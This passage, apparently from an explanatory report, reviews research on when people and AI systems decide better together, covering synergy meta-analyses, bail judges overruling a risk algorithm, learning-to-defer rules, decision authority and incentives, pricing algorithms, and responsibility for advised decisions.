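The notes should have been even more useful for the hotel reviews. Each review was either real or fake, so reversing a wrong answer gave the right one. The AI was right about 2 of 5 reviews in one difficult group and 1 of 5 in the other, so reversing its answers would have given 3 and 4 correct. Someone who did this and followed the AI on the ordinary reviews would have beaten it, scoring 26 out of 30 (87%) without reading any reviews. Participants averaged 69%. The notes did not raise their accuracy on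 the difficult reviews, and participants also rejected much of the AI's good advice on the ordinary ones.

People who outperform the AI don't always achieve synergy with it. In the same study's third task, sorting satellite images, people alone were about 90% accurate and the AI was again 73% accurate, but adding the AI made no significant difference. Even the bird result is uncertain, because with about 23 people in each condition, the gain over people alone had a confidence interval from 0 to 16 points.

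### Generative AI

The experiments in the 2024 analysis mostly involved older kinds of AI, such as image classifiers. In October 2026, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone repeated the analysis in *AutoAnalysis* for generative AI, which produces text, images or code. Almost none of the studies had been in the 2024 analysis, but the pattern was the same.

| | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
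| Results combined | 370 | 1,955 |
| Papers | 74 | 420 |
| Together, compared with people alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| Results that also tested AI alone | 370 | 171 |
| Together, compared with the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.35 |

The last figure comes from only 54 of the 451 experiments, because most researchers never tested the AI alone. When Vaccaro and colleagues left out eight experiments with unusual results, the loss shrank to 0.20 but remained statistically significant. The experiments that tested the AI alone may also differ from the rest. For example, researchers may be more likely to run that test when they expect the AI to do well.

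Results also varied widely around these averages. About 94% of the variation in the synergy results reflects real differences between experiments, not chance in who took part. The experiments differed in their people, tasks and models, and in whether they measured speed, accuracy or creativity, so a manager can't assume that a launch decision would show the average loss, or any loss. The average gain over people alone may be too high, because smaller experiments reported larger gains, which can happen when small studies with disappointing results go unpublished.

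AI agents did almost all of the work of the 2026 analysis. They searched for papers, read them and extracted the numbers, narrowing 15,495 records to 420 papers. The researchers checked samples of 30 papers at each stage. A model from a different company checked separate samples, and its decisions matched the agents' in 90% of cases at the first screening and 83% at the full reading. It found no wrong numbers in 30 papers, but as many as one paper in ten could still contain errors. Many of the experiments used models that are now out of date, because the pipeline accepts only peer-reviewed papers, which take time to appear.

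Combinations did better when people and AI worked on different parts of the task. In most experiments on decisions, the person and the AI each complete the whole task and the person chooses between the answers. A firm could instead have software estimate demand from past sales while the manager estimates how the launch would affect the firm's other products. In 2024 only three experiments had assigned separate subtasks in advance. Their average gain over the better of the person or the AI alone was 0.22, with a confidence interval that included zero. The 2026 analysis found a significant advantage for dividing the work (p = 0.031 for synergy), but the researchers tested many features without correcting for the number of tests, so one or two such results could be due to chance. The advantage may also arise because experiments that divide the work are better designed in other respects.

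Results on explanations differ between the two analyses. In the 2024 analysis, explanations from the AI made no significant difference, while in the 2026 analysis, people gained more over working alone when the AI explained its answers. Generative AI may give better explanations than a classifier could, but the 2026 result may also be due to chance, since it was one of many tests. People recruited through online task websites gained less from AI than other participants did, so experiments that rely on them may underestimate what professionals would gain.

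### Overruling an algorithm at work

Participants in laboratory studies are unlikely to have information that the algorithm lacks. Courts and shops offer a better test, because people there deal with real cases and often do have such information.

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied 37,855 bail cases that 62 judges decided between 2016 and 2020 in a large city on the American east coast. An algorithm advised the judges. It added up points for facts such as a defendant's age and previous convictions, gave a risk score from 1 to 6, and recommended release or detention. Judges overruled it in 18% of cases. They detained 12% of the people it recommended releasing and released 54% of those it recommended detaining.

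A judge may overrule the algorithm because they are stricter or more lenient, which doesn't show how well they predict. The researchers therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. If a judge released 80% of defendants, the researchers compared that decision with releasing the 80% whom the algorithm scored as least risky. They measured accuracy by the share who then missed a court date or were arrested again.

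It is hard to estimate how the algorithm would have done alone, because nobody knows what detained defendants would have done if released. But the court assigned cases to judges almost at random, so the judges saw similar defendants. Suppose that, among people with low risk scores, judges who release 80% see misconduct from 14% of those they release, and judges who release 90% see it from 15%. Extending that trend suggests a rate of 16% if a judge released everyone. Repeating this at different scores gives an estimate for the algorithm alone.

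The judges' overrides raised misconduct by an average of 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70% made overrides no better than random ones. The remaining 10% did better than the algorithm, so synergy was possible.

The successful judges differed from the others in how they used information outside the algorithm's score. They overruled the algorithm about as often, and for defendants with similar recorded characteristics. In a survey, they gave more importance to defendants' mental health, drug use and finances, while the less successful judges gave more to demographic factors such as race. The less successful judges also detained more low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which someone else had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, although that arrest was almost irrelevant to the risk posed by the next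 defendant.

The city's law lets judges consider only the risk of misconduct, so accuracy is a fair test of their decisions. The results were similar when the researchers counted only new arrests or only missed court dates. In a firm, a manager may overrule the software to serve a goal that isn't part of its calculation, such as protecting a supplier's jobs. Judging that decision by accuracy would wrongly treat it as a mistake.

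Evidence from other workplaces also mostly suggests that overruling advice doesn't improve decisions. Angelova and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Hoffman, Kahn and Li, in which managers who often overruled a hiring recommendation ended up with worse employees. They also cite research in which many doctors' departures from guidelines for a heart condition were no better than random. But another study found that doctors and their relatives followed medication guidelines less often than other patients, perhaps because they knew when the guidelines didn't apply.

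*Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (Chakravorti, Fraleigh and colleagues, 2026) describes a large field experiment by Revilla and colleagues on forecasting retail demand. Automated forecasts did best when demand was uncertain and the forecast covered a short period. Human adjustments improved forecasts when demand was stable and the period was long. These results count against the common view that people are most needed when uncertainty is high. People may react to random jumps in sales, but over longer periods they may know about plans that past sales don't reflect.

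Better forecasts don't guarantee better results. In a study of bakeries by Fahse and colleagues, which Chakravorti and colleagues also describe, AI support improved forecasts of the next day's sales and reduced waste, but total sales fell. To see how this can happen, suppose a loaf costs 1 to bake and sells for 4, and demand is equally likely to be 80, 100 or 120 loaves. A baker who used to make 120 and now makes the forecast average of 100 throws away about 13 fewer loaves a day on average, but sells about 7 fewer. Average daily profit falls from 280 to about 273. Even when a forecast of average demand is accurate, baking more than that can be the better decision.

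### When the machine is much stronger

*Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting* (Ming, 2026) compared three-person teams with and without a language model. The teams forecast events that resolved between November 2025 and January 2026 on Polymarket, a website where people bet on real outcomes. Team members discussed the questions together, then each entered their own probability. Ming measured accuracy with the Brier score, where lower is better.

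| Forecasters | People | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 35 | 0.147 |
| People who mostly adopted the model's answer | 24 | 0.104 |
| People who used the model to check their own guess | 9 | 0.317 |
| People who reasoned back and forth with the model | 9 | 0.038 |
| Four models alone, average | – | 0.055 |
| Market price | – | 0.035 |

The 42 people who had a model scored about 0.136 on average, only slightly better than people working alone and far worse than the models. Those who used the model to confirm a guess did worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by answering 50% every time. Only the nine who reasoned with the model outperformed it, and they were roughly level with the market. These nine scored higher on measures of curiosity, intellectual humility and seeing other people's points of view. General cognitive ability predicted who forecast well among people working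 alone, but not among those with a model.

This is a pilot study, and the small group's success is its least certain result. Ming sorted people into the three groups afterwards by how they had worked, so the groups may differ in ways unrelated to working style. The small group's lead over the models was not statistically significant (p = 0.06). Teammates had discussed the same questions, so nine people provide less evidence than nine independent forecasters would. People who supposedly adopted the model's answer scored 0.104, worse than even the weakest of the four models (0.071), so they must have changed or ignored much of its advice. The finding that most people did worse than the models is better supported, and it matches the Kickstarter tournament, where combining the best investor's ranking with the best model's gave no gain.

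The gap can be even wider in medicine. In October 2026 Microsoft published a study of MAI-DxO, a system in which several AI agents question one another's conclusions before settling on a diagnosis. It started each case from a short description, then asked questions, ordered tests and revised its view. According to *Microsoft claims new AI diagnosis tool up to 4 times more accurate* (2026), it correctly diagnosed 83% of 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, while generalist doctors who could consult reference materials correctly diagnosed 36%. On 325 emergency cases, it was right in 80% and the doctors in 47%.

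Punto Informatico's *Microsoft sviluppa una Superintelligenza medica* notes that each doctor worked alone and that no specialists took part, although hospitals would normally send them such difficult cases. GPT-5, the language model inside the system, got 78.9% of the hard cases right with a short prompt, so most of the advantage came from the model, and the arrangement of agents added only about four points. Libnanews' *Medical Diagnosis* (2026) adds that the consultations were simulated in writing. When a case file didn't contain the answer to a question, software could make up a plausible one. The study measured diagnoses but not patient outcomes, and Microsoft plans a trial with real patients at a Boston hospital.

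The study did not test doctors working with the system, but its figures indicate that synergy would be hard to achieve. If the doctors' mistakes and the system's were independent, only the doctor would be right in about 6% of the hard cases, and only the system in about 53%. A doctor who could always tell which of them was right would raise accuracy from the system's 83% to 89%. But when exactly one of them is right, it is the system about nine times out of ten, so overruling it improves accuracy only if the doctor can recognise the exceptions. A doctor who lacked the knowledge to make the diagnosis may also lack the knowledge to do that. The potential gain is smaller if the same cases are difficult for both, as research on correlated errors suggests they often are.

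### What people know and machines don't

A common reply to these results is that experiments leave out information that people have and algorithms lack. Meehl himself gave the classic example. A formula predicts with 90% confidence that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, because he goes every week, but someone who has just learned that he broke his leg should ignore the formula. The Kickstarter tournament excluded such information, because everyone read the same summaries.

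The judges' reports in the bail study contained facts that the score ignored, such as homelessness, signs of mental illness and an officer's warning that the defendant might harm someone. Some of these facts were useful, as the best judges showed. But most judges did worse than the score because they gave weight to facts that predicted little, such as an out-of-state address. In a 1989 review, Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Meehl argued that experts who are allowed to make exceptions tend to make too many. A firm therefore needs to know whether its managers use their extra information well.

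How often a manager's vetoes must be right to be worthwhile depends on the forecast. Suppose the software gives a 0.9 chance of good demand, but the manager vetoes the launch because of a fact that would make failure certain. If the fact is real, the veto saves the launch cost of 10. If the manager has misread the situation, the veto loses an expected profit of 14.4 − 10 = 4.4. Vetoes therefore gain money on average if more than about 31% of them rest on a real fact. At a forecast of 0.7, a mistaken veto loses only 1.2, so the threshold falls to about 11%. A manager can therefore reasonably overrule a forecast of 0.7 on much weaker grounds than would justify overruling one of 0.9.

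In the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, radiologists made better diagnoses when they saw the patient's history. But software can now read such histories too. In a study reported in Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing* (2026), an AI model outperformed two experienced physicians on real emergency cases, using only the electronic records and the limited information available to the physicians at the time. The comparison involved just two physicians, but it weakens the argument that machines succeed only on textbook cases. Increasingly, the only knowledge that people have and software lacks is what nobody has written down, such as a remark that a rival's sales director made at a trade fair.

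People can contribute what they know without having the final word. Chakravorti and colleagues built a market in which people and software agents bet on whether published scientific findings would hold up if other researchers repeated the studies. Every trade moved the price, which served as the forecast. People could trade on what they knew about the field, while the agents relied on the results of 402 earlier replications. The mixed markets matched or beat agent-only markets in most fields, but not in marketing or education. Each field had only five test studies, too few to show where people's knowledge helps.

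A manager could do something similar by telling the software about the rival's plans and asking for a new forecast. The software would then determine how much weight to give that information, which may be an advantage because most of the bail judges went wrong in weighing facts. This works less well if the software has no past cases in which such a remark turned out to be true or false.

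## Rules for deciding which cases go to whom

Instead of combining a person's answer with the software's on every case, a firm can give each case to whichever is likely to handle it better. The 2026 meta-analysis found signs that people and AI do better when they divide the work. Under a deferral rule, software decides some cases and passes the rest to a person.

### Deferral as a calculation

For each case, the rule estimates the expected loss if the software decides, the expected loss if a person decides, and the cost of the person's time. The software decides the case if its expected loss is lower than the sum of the other two.

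Suppose an insurer receives routine, mixed and unusual claims in equal numbers. The software is right about 95% of the routine claims, 75% of the mixed ones and 55% of the unusual ones. A claims handler is right 80% of the time on each type. Each wrong answer counts as a loss of 1, so the expected loss from errors is the chance of being wrong. The handler's time adds a loss of 0.02 per claim.

| Claim | Software's expected loss | Handler's expected loss plus time | Who decides |
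|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 0.05 | 0.22 | Software |
| Mixed | 0.25 | 0.22 | Handler |
| Unusual | 0.45 | 0.22 | Handler |

With this split, the insurer decides 85% of claims correctly, compared with 75% if the software decided everything and 80% if the handler did.

Now suppose the handler is right about only 70% of mixed claims. The handler's loss on those claims rises to 0.32, above the software's 0.25, so the software should take them. The insurer then gets 83.3% of all claims right, compared with 81.7% under the old split. The software's accuracy on mixed claims hasn't changed, so a rule based only on that accuracy would not have reassigned them.

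Some mistakes usually cause larger losses than others. In the manager's case, launching into bad demand loses 10 and missing good demand loses 6. If the forecast probability of good demand is p, the software's expected loss is 10(1 − p) when it launches and 6p when it takes the safe option. Suppose the manager can investigate a product, which takes time worth 0.2, judges demand correctly 80% of the time whatever the forecast, and decides on that judgement alone. The manager's expected loss, including time, is 2.2 − 0.8p. The software's loss is lower when p is above about 0.85 or below about 0.32, so it should launch the most promising products, reject the least promising and pass the rest to the manager.

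### How software learns to defer

Researchers had long used rejection learning, which trains a model to decline cases when it is unsure and gives it a fixed penalty for each one. The fixed penalty treats whoever takes over as equally good at every case. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) replaced it with the person's actual loss on each case and called the result learning to defer. In the paper's example, software is poor at detecting melanomas without pigment. If the doctor is even worse at detecting them, the software should decide those cases despite its uncertainty.

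The same reasoning applies to fairness. If a judge is biased against a group, less biased software should pass fewer of that group's cases to the judge. Madras and colleagues added a penalty for unequal error rates between groups and tested the method with three kinds of simulated decision-maker, one accurate, one strongly biased, and one whose accuracy varied between groups. They report fairer decisions with all three, though the data were partly artificial.

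Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, train such a system by treating "defer" as one more answer the model can give. Training rewards the correct answer and, if the person was right about that case, also rewards "defer". They prove that the ideal solution gives "defer" the highest score whenever the person is more likely to be right than the model's best answer.

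Consider a claim that the insurer should either pay or refuse, where the likelier answer has a 75% chance of being correct and the handler is right 80% of the time. The ideal scores are 0.75/1.8 = 0.42 for the likelier answer, 0.25/1.8 = 0.14 for the other and 0.80/1.8 = 0.44 for "defer". "Defer" scores highest, so the software passes the claim to the handler. These scores ignore the cost of the handler's time, which the method can include. Training requires the correct answers and a record of the person's decisions, but not of how confident the person felt.

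Mozannar and Sontag point out that software can't specialise if it is trained to be as accurate as possible on all cases and its confidence is compared with the person's only afterwards. Suppose half of all cases are of a kind that the person always gets right. A small model trained on everything is 70% accurate on both halves, so passing the person's half to them gives 85% overall. If the model had been trained mainly on the other half and reached 90% there, the total would have been 95%. This matters most when the model or the data are limited, because a more powerful model with enough data can learn both halves well.

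### Where deferral rules break

A firm may have few records of its people's decisions. In the original insurance example, the handler should take the mixed claims if they are right more than 77% of the time. With only 50 recorded decisions, a handler who is truly right 80% of the time would appear to fall below that level nearly 30% of the time. The loss from this mistake would be small, at 0.03 per claim, because the handler and the software perform almost equally well. Small samples are more dangerous when the two differ greatly on a rare kind of case. *Learning To Defer To A Population With Limited Demonstrations* (2025) is one of several papers on training deferral rules when human answers are scarce.

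The standard method also assumes that new cases resemble the training cases, but cases can change. Suppose fraudsters learn to imitate routine claims, and the software's accuracy on those falls from 95% to 70%. If the rule stays the same, the insurer gets 76.7% right, worse than the handler working alone. The insurer also can't tell how well the handler would do on routine claims, because the handler no longer sees them. It could send a few to the handler at random, though in normal times each one would cost 0.17 more than leaving it to the software.

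Unreliable confidence scores do similar damage. If the software reports 85% confidence on unusual claims but is right on only 55% of them, its apparent loss is 0.15, which is lower than the handler's 0.22, so the rule leaves those claims with the software. Accuracy again falls to 76.7%. A firm should therefore estimate the software's losses from checked results wherever it can.

People's accuracy also varies over time. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, cite a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms. The radiologists correctly cleared 82.74% of healthy patients in the early morning but 71.70% in the late morning. If the claims handler tired in the same way, mixed claims should go to the handler early in the day and to the software later.

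Mou and colleagues built a system that tracks a person's recent right and wrong answers and adjusts which cases it passes to them. It gets this information only from the cases it defers, so between those cases it relies on the last result. It consistently outperformed ordinary deferral in tests on photographs, chest X-rays and hate speech. The experts in these tests were simulated, although the photograph test used patterns of decline from real people who had labelled images.

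Deferral can change how well people work. The records used for training usually come from people who saw every kind of case, but once the software takes the routine claims, the handler sees only difficult ones. If that lowers the handler's accuracy from 80% to 70%, the software should take the mixed claims too, leaving the handler only the unusual ones. The insurer then gets 80% of claims right, the same as the handler did alone, so it saves two thirds of the handler's time but gains no accuracy. A firm can detect such a decline in its people's accuracy only by measuring it again after the rule is in use.

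### Authority and the incentive to investigate

Deferral rules treat a person's skill as fixed, but how hard people investigate may depend on whether they will make the decision. *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) models this problem using Aghion and Tirole's theory of formal and real authority.

In the model, a firm must choose a project, and choosing well requires finding out what each project is worth. The software finds this out with probability E and then recommends the project that is best for the firm. An employee finds it out with a probability that depends on effort, and prefers a slightly different project. Whoever has authority chooses the project if they know the projects' values, and otherwise accepts the other's recommendation.

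Suppose the firm gets 10 from its favourite project and 8 from the employee's, and the employee gets 1 from their own favourite and 0.5 from the firm's. Effort reduces the employee's payoff by half the square of their chance of success. The employee then chooses a chance of success of 1 − 0.5E if they have authority and 1 − E if the software does, so better software (a higher E) makes them work less in both cases.

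| Software's chance of success (E) | Employee's chance, with authority | Firm's payoff if employee has authority | Employee's chance, without authority | Firm's payoff if software has authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 8.00 | 1.00 | 8.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 7.25 | 0.50 | 7.00 |
| 0.75 | 0.63 | 7.81 | 0.25 | 8.00 |
| 0.9 | 0.55 | 8.45 | 0.10 | 9.08 |

With software that succeeds half the time, the firm should leave authority with the employee, who then investigates more. But it would do better still without the software, because the employee relies on it too much. Software that succeeds 90% of the time is good enough to take over. (The paper's shortcut for comparing the two arrangements turns one ratio upside down, so these figures come directly from its payoff formulas.)

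Athey and colleagues conclude that a firm may sometimes prefer software that is less reliable than it could be. They describe "antagonistic" software, which the firm biases towards projects that the employee dislikes, so that the employee works harder to avoid them. In this example, the employee's effort is very sensitive to the software's quality. Better software would always help if effort were less sensitive, or if the employee's preferences were far from the firm's. The paper offers no data on which situation is more common. A firm would also find it hard to keep deliberately bad advice secret, and employees who found out might ignore the software when it was right.

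A firm can apply the basic point without weakening its software. If it wants a manager to talk to customers before a launch, it should be careful about announcing that the software will decide.

### Two people and a machine

A firm can have a person and a machine decide a case separately, keep their answer if they agree, and have a second person decide if they don't. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) studies this procedure, which doesn't require the firm to predict whether the person or the machine will be right.

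Suppose each person and the machine are right 80% of the time and make independent mistakes. The confirmation tree is then right 89.6% of the time, the same as a majority vote of three people. The tree uses an average of 1.32 human judgements per case, while the vote uses 2.32 if the third person votes only to break a tie.

With the insurer's original figures, the tree would get 88% of claims right, compared with 85% for deferral. It would need 1.35 human judgements per claim instead of 0.67, but at 0.02 each, the gain in accuracy outweighs the extra judgements. The tree would be slightly less accurate than the software alone on routine claims (94.4% against 95%), so the insurer could leave those to the software and use the tree for the others.

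This advantage depends on the second handler making different mistakes from the first. If the two always gave the same answer, the tree would return the first handler's decision, at 80% accuracy and a higher cost.

Berger and colleagues tested the tree by combining judgements from six existing datasets on skin cancer, deepfake videos, criminal rearrest and geopolitical forecasts. In all six, it was more accurate than a three-person majority vote, by 2.3 to 10.4 percentage points, but less accurate than the machine alone. It used 28% to 44% fewer human judgements than the vote. In five of the datasets, people agreed with one another more than they agreed with the machine, so the tiebreaker often repeated the first person's mistake.

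The tree therefore makes most sense where a firm would otherwise use several people, or where the law or public trust requires a person to approve each decision. The results also come from recombining old answers, whereas in a real firm, a tiebreaker who knows that a colleague and the software disagree might simply trust the software.

A firm can also adjust the machine's vote to suit the costs of different mistakes. If the machine always votes against a launch, both people must favour launching before the firm goes ahead. If it always votes in favour, one person's support is enough. With a threshold between these extremes, the machine votes for a launch only when the forecast is high enough. The manager's firm would set a fairly high threshold because a bad launch costs more than a missed opportunity.

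### Accuracy, reach and shared aims

The rules so far distinguish software from people mainly by accuracy. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) also considers whether the delegate's goals match yours and what options it has that you don't (its reach). People already weigh these informally when they hire a financial adviser, who benefits from fees they would rather not pay.

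In one example, Alice can open a box that is equally likely to contain −5, 3 or 8, or leave it closed and get nothing. Opening it is worth 2 on average. If she lets Bob decide, he can first rule out one of the two values that aren't in the box. He would earn her 2.33 on average if he wanted the same as she does. But half the time he values every payoff 4 higher than she does, and the other half 3 lower, so he sometimes makes the wrong choice for her. He earns her only 1.92 on average, less than she gets by always opening the box, so she should decide for herself.

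The best choice of decision-maker can also depend on reach, the range of situations each one could face. In another example, Alice and Bob think alike, but Alice will face one of three boxes and Bob one of five. His two additional boxes are worth 2.5 and 5 on average. If each box is equally likely, Alice expects 0.67 by choosing for herself and 1.9 by sending Bob, so she could pay him up to 1.23 and still gain. Similarly, software that can negotiate with hundreds of suppliers at once might be worth using even if its bargaining is only average. Greater reach is dangerous when the delegate's aims differ from the person's, because the delegate may also have harmful options that the person would never have had.

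Delegating a particular kind of decision requires only that you expect to do better on average. Herrmann and colleagues prove that being willing to delegate every possible decision requires much more. You would have to agree with the delegate's preferences between every pair of options once you knew what it believed and wanted. A manager could therefore reasonably let software set delivery schedules without trusting it to choose which products the firm makes.

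Their framework assumes that both parties maximise expected utility and that the person can put probabilities on the delegate's beliefs and aims. Neither assumption is safe with current AI systems, but a manager can still compare a tool's accuracy, aims and reach without exact numbers. For example, even if a supplier's sales forecasts are accurate on average, it may be a mistake to let them decide which products to launch if the supplier earns commission on launches.

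### Moving authority as evidence arrives

A firm that makes similar decisions repeatedly can adjust how much authority it gives an AI. Dixon (2026), in *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty*, proposes doing this with a weighted average of the AI's recommendation and one from a process the firm has already validated. If the AI recommends putting 80% of a fund into shares, the validated process recommends 50%, and the AI's weight is 0.3, the fund puts in 59%.

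The policy sets the weight by using Bayes' rule to update its beliefs about market conditions and by checking how reliable the AI has been. A change in the AI's stated confidence alone doesn't affect the weight. The policy also lowers the weight when Belief-at-Risk rises. This measure is the product of the firm's uncertainty about market conditions, one plus how sharply its beliefs have just changed, and its expected loss under those beliefs.

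Suppose a crisis would cost 4 and calm conditions would cost nothing. If the firm thinks the two equally likely and hasn't changed its mind recently, the measure is 2. If it then becomes 90% sure of a crisis, the measure rises to 2.3. But if it becomes 99% sure, the measure falls to about 0.5, because the firm is almost certain. The formula therefore can't be the only safeguard, so the policy includes a separate penalty for the risk of the investment itself.

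Dixon simulated investment decisions with AI of varying quality, running each situation 500 times. The table shows average yearly growth.

| Quality of the AI | Usual process | AI alone | Adaptive policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | 2.0% | −0.4% | 1.3% |
| Good at first, then failing | 5.3% | −2.5% | 5.6% |
| Improving | 4.1% | 7.5% | 5.0% |
| Very good | 4.7% | 8.9% | 6.1% |

The policy avoids most of the damage from bad AI but gives up most of the gain from good AI. In a separate comparison with five simpler rules, it scored highest in three of four situations, and a rule that quickly reverted to the usual process did best when the AI was persistently poor. The scoring penalises giving the AI authority when risk is high, which the policy is designed to avoid. On risk-adjusted returns alone, the policy had the same average rank as a rule based on the AI's stated confidence.

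Blending human and algorithmic judgements suits a fund, which can hold any mixture of assets. A firm can't launch 30% of a product, although a regional trial may approximate a partial launch.

### Binding delegation and advice that people can overrule

Firms often let people overrule software, partly because people are then more willing to use it. Normann, Rulié and colleagues (2025), in *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?*, tested the effect of this when the decision also affects a rival. Pairs of participants ran competing firms and repeatedly chose a price from 0 to 5. Sixty computerised customers, who would pay at most 4, bought from the cheaper firm or divided equally if the prices matched. The 300 participants each played five games, changing opponents between games.

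One group could hand over all pricing to the software for a whole game, a second could take the software's price as advice and overrule it, and a third had no software. The software had learned to keep prices high. It started at 4, dropped to 1 if the rival undercut it, and returned to 4 once both firms had charged 1. A rival who undercut it would earn 180 and then 30, an average of 105, whereas cooperating earned 120 every time.

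Participants chose the software 82% of the time when they could overrule it and 53% of the time when they couldn't. The table shows the average profit per firm in each period.

| Arrangement | Both firms use it | One firm uses it | Neither uses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binding | 120.00 | user 57.46, rival 95.22 | 50.34 |
| Can be overruled | 68.66 | user 60.77, rival 61.49 | 70.00 |

When both firms had bound themselves, neither could undercut the other, and they earned the maximum joint profit. With advice, participants often undercut the recommended price of 4. They also often refused to charge 1 when the software recommended it, which delayed the return to high prices.

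Many participants who kept control of their prices also undercut rivals who had bound themselves, even though cooperating would have earned them more. The software became less popular over the five games. By the last game, average market prices were 3.12 without software, about 2.7 with binding delegation and about 2.2 with advice.

Being free to overrule the software removed most of its value to the firms, because it worked only if the rival could expect it to follow through. Customers benefited from the lower prices, and competition authorities worry about this kind of software. The experiment doesn't show that binding delegation is better for decisions with no rival to influence, such as granting bail or making a diagnosis.

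### When a decision happens once

Most of these rules depend on having many similar cases. A firm can estimate an error rate for routine claims because it handles thousands of them, but it may enter a new market only once. Nobody knows how often the software or the manager is right about such decisions, and an adaptive policy has no results to learn from until after the decision is made.

Suppose the firm thinks the software's chance of making the right choice is between 0.6 and 0.9 and the manager's is between 0.65 and 0.75. A cautious firm that compares the worst cases will let the manager decide. A firm that wants to limit its largest possible regret will choose the software, because the manager could be up to 0.25 less accurate than the software, while the software could be at most 0.15 less accurate than the manager. The two rules can therefore give different answers about who should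 decide, just as they can about whether to launch.

Herrmann and colleagues think their approach suits one-off, high-impact decisions better than trial and error does, because it relies on what the person expects and doesn't need a track record. But expectations about a new kind of decision may be little more than guesses. The approach's questions about aims and reach are still useful, because a manager can often answer them by looking at who built the software, what it was trained to predict and what it can do without approval.

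The firm may also be able to choose a procedure without knowing anyone's error rate, by considering only which mistake would be worse. If a failed launch could bankrupt it, the firm can require the manager and the software to agree before launching. If the decision is a cheap trial, support from either could be enough. Agreement still means little unless the two judgements are independent.

The argument about incentives also still holds, at least in direction. A manager who expects the software to decide has less reason to investigate, and in a new market the manager's investigation may be the only source of information about that market. The firm could therefore give the manager the final decision even if it suspects the software is slightly more accurate, provided the manager does investigate.

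## Who is answerable for an advised decision

When a manager launches on a 0.7 forecast of good demand and demand turns out bad, the owners will want to know who was responsible. "Responsible" has several meanings, and a different person can be responsible in each sense.

### Four senses of responsibility

A person may be responsible for an outcome because they caused it, or for a decision because it is their job to make it. They may also owe others an explanation, deserve blame, or have to bear the loss. The legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart made a similar list in 1968, which also included the mental capacity to be responsible at all. *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) revises that kind of list for AI and treats owing an explanation, which it calls accountability, as a form of responsibility in its own right.

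A person can cause harm without deserving blame. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a handbook chapter, gives the example of a scientist who stumbles when a fly gets in her eye, breaks a glass tube and releases a poison that kills her colleagues. She caused the deaths, but she would deserve blame only if, say, she had dropped the tube on purpose or neglected a safety rule.

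In the launch example, the manager, the forecast and perhaps a rival that cut its prices all helped to cause the loss. The other senses of responsibility depend on what went wrong.

| What happened | Who had the duty to decide | Who owes an explanation | Who deserves blame | Who bears the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The forecast was sound and the firm was unlucky | Manager | Manager | Nobody | Owners |
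| The manager ignored complaints from test customers | Manager | Manager | Manager | Owners |
| The supplier hid the software's poor record in new markets | Manager | Manager and supplier | Supplier | Owners, unless the supplier compensates them |
| The software launched the product itself, under a rule that a director approved without testing | Director, when approving the rule | Director | Director | Owners |

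When a firm was unlucky, nobody deserves blame, because some good bets fail whether a person or an algorithm made the forecast. The manager can still owe the board an explanation, because without one the board can't tell bad luck from carelessness.

### The responsibility gap

Matthias (2004) argued in *The responsibility gap* that learning machines can cause harm for which nobody meets the conditions for blame. He starts from the common view that people are responsible only if they knew the relevant facts and could freely choose between alternatives. With an ordinary product, the instructions usually determine who is responsible. If a candle burns down a house during normal use, the person who lit it is responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is.

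A learning machine changes its own rules while it works, so neither the manufacturer nor the user can predict exactly what it will do. In one of Matthias's examples, a group of lifts that adapt to the traffic in an office tower leave an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, which makes the executive miss an important meeting. The manufacturer did not program this behaviour and could not have foreseen it. It also can't promise to remove such errors, because the lifts learn by trial and error.

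Having an expert check everything the machine does may defeat its purpose. Matthias describes software that diagnoses lung cancer in rural areas with no experienced pathologist. If every area had an expert to check the diagnoses, nobody would need the software. He concludes that society is unwilling to give up such machines and so has to deal with a gap in responsibility.

Matthias's argument is weakest on statistics. He allows that a manufacturer may know how often its lifts perform badly, but dismisses this knowledge because it doesn't guarantee what will happen in a single case. Nobody who decides under risk has such a guarantee, and the board can still ask a manager who launched on a forecast of 0.7 whether the risk was worth taking. His argument is stronger under deep uncertainty, where nobody has a reliable failure rate. It also applies more clearly to machines that act alone than to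 advice, since a manager who receives a forecast still chooses what to do with it.

*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* argues that people can be responsible for harm even if they had no control at the moment it occurred. A driver with epilepsy who injures a cyclist during a seizure has no control of the car, but few people would excuse the driver, who knew that a seizure was possible and chose to drive. Similarly, a firm that lets software approve launches doesn't know which ones will fail, but it knows that some will. The chapter accepts that possibly nobody is responsible when the harm was unforeseeable. The comparison with the driver fits a director who adopted the software better than a manager required to use it, because the manager did not choose the risk.

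In *AI and Responsibility*, Kiener argues that the real difficulty is that too many people are responsible. He separates answering for harm from deserving blame, using the philosopher Bernard Williams's example of a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. The driver deserves no blame, but it would be callous of him to act as if the death had nothing to do with him, and the child's parents are entitled to hear what happened. In Kiener's account, people owe such an answer if they caused the harm and had an obligation to guard against it.

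This condition can cover many people at once. In one of Kiener's examples, an engineer's software speeds up a car when its sensors mistake a brief gap in fog for clear weather. The car's owner has fitted fuel-saving tyres that grip badly in the wet. The car crashes only because of the speed and the tyres together. Both people owe the victims an explanation, and the engineer's explanation doesn't reduce what the owner owes.

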